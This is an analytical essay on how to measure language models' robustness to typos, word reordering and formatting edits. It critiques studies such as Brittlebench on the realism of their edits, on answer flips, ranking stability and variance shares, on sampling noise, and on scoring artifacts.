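A perturbation is realistic if the errors it produces resemble users' errors in kind and number. The best comparison would use errors collected from real messages. Moradi and Samwald approximated this by replacing words with misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones. This lowered RoBERTa's score for classifying questions from 93.1 to 60.5, while randomly inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating letters lowered it to between 76.3 and 80.8. The common misspellings lowered scores more than any other character-level edit for all four models on all five tasks.

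Moradi and Samwald do not explain this. One possible reason is that commonly misspelled words tend to be long and informative, such as "fluorescent", while a random typo often falls in a word like "what". If so, tests that use random typos underestimate the harm ordinary spelling mistakes do to these older models.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares two artificial methods of producing typos. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged keyboard-based typos more natural than naive ones, by 13.5 to 7.2 in English and by 12.2 to 0.6 in Armenian. In Arabic the difference was not significant. The published description treats these figures as counts out of ten, which is impossible for 13.5, so they are better evidence of which method looked more natural than of how natural its typos looked. Higher typo rates looked less natural with either method. If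 realism is the standard, misspelling every second word is a stress test, because few people make that many typos.

Readers can understand a text that nobody would write, so checking that they understand it does not show that it is realistic. Moradi and Samwald showed altered texts beside their originals to 20 participants. For character-level edits, repeated words and changes in the number or tense of verbs, participants found 94% of the altered texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. Those texts contained one to three edits, so the figure does not cover Brittlebench's typo setting.

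Participants judged only 39% of the texts with deleted words, synonyms, negations or reordered words to be meaningful and consistent with their labels. Another 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. Moradi and Samwald had corrected or discarded such texts by hand for the first three edits, which took about a minute per text, but they did not check the reordered texts. Some of RoBERTa's drop from 94.9 to 79.0 on reordered question-answering texts may therefore come from texts that no longer made sense.

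Tran's library marks an edit as in scope if it is a natural, meaning-preserving change to the surface of a text that a real user could produce. This excludes hidden instructions, which change the task. The rule allows lookalike letters and even a control character that makes many programs display the text backwards, because they keep the words the same and add no instruction. Since the rule doesn't consider how often users make each edit, a tester who wants to estimate losses in everyday use still has to choose the common edits from the list and set their rates, ideally from real messages.

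### Artificial edits as probes

Unrealistic edits can still reveal how a model works. Moradi and Samwald reordered words to test whether a system uses their order or only their presence. XLNet, which was trained to predict words in many different orders, fell from 92.0 to 83.1 at classifying questions, while BERT fell from 90.4 to 74.5. On the same task, ELMo, an older model that builds its representation of each word from letters, lost 8.8 points to character-level edits, about half as many as RoBERTa.

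A probe is misleading when someone treats its result as a forecast of everyday performance. Zhang and colleagues encourage this reading when they present shuffled words and leet spelling as simulations of real-world noise.

Brittlebench's largest losses also come from an edit that few people would make, which puts five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. A program that assembles prompts might do this by mistake. The table shows how many points some of the models lost to this edit and to typos, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

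| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Loss from quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 21.6 |

Typos lowered every model's score by between 4 and 10 points. The loss from quotation marks varied far more between models, and they barely affected the two commercial models.

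### Accuracy drops and flips

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench* gives its largest average loss as about 21%, measured in percentage points. An earlier version that Tran cites gave 12%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, losing half of its correct answers. Qwen3-8B lost 16.5 points, about a fifth of its correct answers. A report that mixes absolute and relative losses can make either model look more fragile.

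Averages can also hide flips entirely, as the exchange of names showed. Tran gives a real case from an unpublished study, in which exchanging easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty answers on each model.

Tran's examples come from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The edit altered only the question, not the answer options. The scoring program took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, with no random sampling, so the edit probably did cause the flips. But some flips may come from questions on which two options had almost equal probabilities, where any harmless edit could change the answer. Counting flips under another mild edit, such as a doubled space, would show whether confusable words are unusually disruptive.

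### Rankings

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so a tester may care more about whether the ranking changes than about how much scores fall. Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Without worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation between the original and new orders averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for surrounding line breaks. For comparison, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping three separate adjacent pairs gives 0.83.

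The 63% figure includes any change in rankings on individual benchmarks. Rankings based on the published averages over six benchmarks are much more stable. Nine of the fifteen edits, including all six word-level ones, leave the order of the six models unchanged, and each of the others swaps one pair of adjacent models. The 63% figure therefore matters more to someone choosing a model for a single task than to someone comparing overall averages.

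Chance also reorders models. If two models are equally good, a second run without any edit will often reverse their order. The right comparison for the 63% is the rate of ranking changes between repeated clean runs, which Romanou and colleagues did not measure.

### Share of variance

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from differences between questions and how much from different versions of the same question. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *D* be the question. Then

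Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *D*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *D*)].

The term E[*Y* | *D*] is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. Its variance is large when some questions are much harder than others. The remaining term is the average variance within each question, which is large when the model gets some versions right and others wrong. The brittleness score is this within-question variance divided by the total variance.

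By this measure, edits account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. However, a high share does not necessarily mean that many answers are unstable. Compare two models on 100 questions:

| | Always right | Always wrong | Right on half the versions | Accuracy | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85% | 20% |
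| Model B | 95 | 0 | 5 | 97.5% | 51% |

Model B has half as many unstable questions but a much higher brittleness score, because it has so little other variation. A tester should therefore report the within-question variance as well as its share of the total variance.

Guessing also raises the score. A model that guesses afresh on every version of a question has the same expected accuracy on every question, so all of its variance is within questions and its score is 100%. More than half of the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, was within questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on these benchmarks and differ mainly in robustness, but guessing could produce the same pattern on the hardest questions.

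### Running the clean text again

Some answers would have changed without the edit, as Rauba and colleagues warned. Romanou and colleagues write out a fuller formula that separates this variation. With *P* for the version of the question, it is

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *D*]) + E[Var(E[*Y* | *D*, *P*] | *D*)] + E[Var(*Y* | *D*, *P*)].

The last term is the variation between runs on exactly the same text. Estimating it takes at least two runs, but Brittlebench has only one. Romanou and colleagues assume that this variation is negligible when a model's output is nearly deterministic. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, but acknowledge that commercial models may still vary, in which case that variation counts as brittleness.

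Sampling alone can produce many flips. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and never changes its answers to the other 900. Two runs on the clean text will disagree on about 50 answers. A tester who runs the clean text once and the perturbed text once and finds 50 flips has no evidence that the edit did anything.

Subtracting the flips between two clean runs from the flips after the edit is not quite enough. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p* before the edit and *q* after it, the two answers differ in correctness with probability

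*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* in its original version and *q* in its edited version. When *p* is 0.5, the chance of a flip, where one answer is right and the other wrong, is 0.5 whatever *q* is. If 100 questions in a 1,000-question test are this uncertain, an edit that made the model fail all of them every time would lower accuracy by five points, yet it would produce about 50 flips among them, the same as an edit with no effect. It is better to run both versions several times and compare how often the model gets each question right.

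Averaging over *K* runs divides the sampling variance by *K*. In the example, with one run of each version, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points from sampling, so a loss has to exceed 1.4 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. Ten runs of each version lower that threshold to about 0.4 points.

Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, two models that each score about 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual significance test if the tester treats their results as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the requirement to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Averaging should help a perturbation test in the same way.

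Fixing the random seed is a poor substitute for running each test several times. Wang calls it brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. Editing the text also changes the probabilities from which the model draws its words, so the same seed can lead to different answers even if the model is no less likely to be right.

When an edit leaves a text unchanged, any flip on that text must have another cause, so these texts already provide some of this control. Tran's catalogue also includes an edit that returns every text unchanged. Running it several times alongside the other edits gives the tester a baseline flip rate to compare with theirs.

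Noise is especially misleading when a tester reports only the largest of several losses. If six edits do no harm and each measured loss has an independent error of one point, the largest will average about 1.3 points. The confidence intervals in *Brittlebench* do not account for this, because they cover only the choice of benchmarks, yet they are still wide. For the most harmful word-level edit, Claude Opus 4.5's loss has an interval from 4.2 to 10.1 points and GPT-5's from 4.1 to 17.2, so the results do not show which model is more fragile.

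### When the scoring method causes the failure

Repeated runs do not help if the scoring program rejects correct answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 with 12 versions of each benchmark's instructions. It compared standard automatic scoring with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. The standard methods either looked for an answer in a fixed format or, for multiple-choice questions, compared the probabilities the tested model assigned to the options.

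Under standard scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points and raised the average rank correlation between rankings of four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the standard program already recognised equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave almost the same correlation.

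Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. Their human check supports this for average scores but shows that many individual answers still changed. Annotators marked the replies to 50 questions per benchmark, and only 73% were right under all 12 prompt versions or wrong under all 12. On GPQA the share was 52%. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

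The experiment varied instructions and answer formats, so its results may not apply to typos in the question. But they are a reason for caution about Tran's fifty flips, which also come from comparing the probabilities of answer options. Asking the models to write out their answers would show how many flips remain.

Brittlebench's scoring program accepts only a letter inside a specified tag. When the prompt included worked examples, putting quotation marks around it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the required form. That failure matters for a program that depends on the tag, but the lower score doesn't show that the quotation marks made the model worse at answering the questions.

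A separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 excluded questions for which the program could not extract an answer. Three word-level edits lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 with it. In the main results, the same edits lowered it by an average of 5.1 points. Unreadable answers may account for some of the difference, but so may the averaging method, because the main results give each benchmark equal weight while the separate experiment pools all the questions. Counting wrong and unreadable answers separately in both the clean and perturbed runs would show how much of a loss comes from each.
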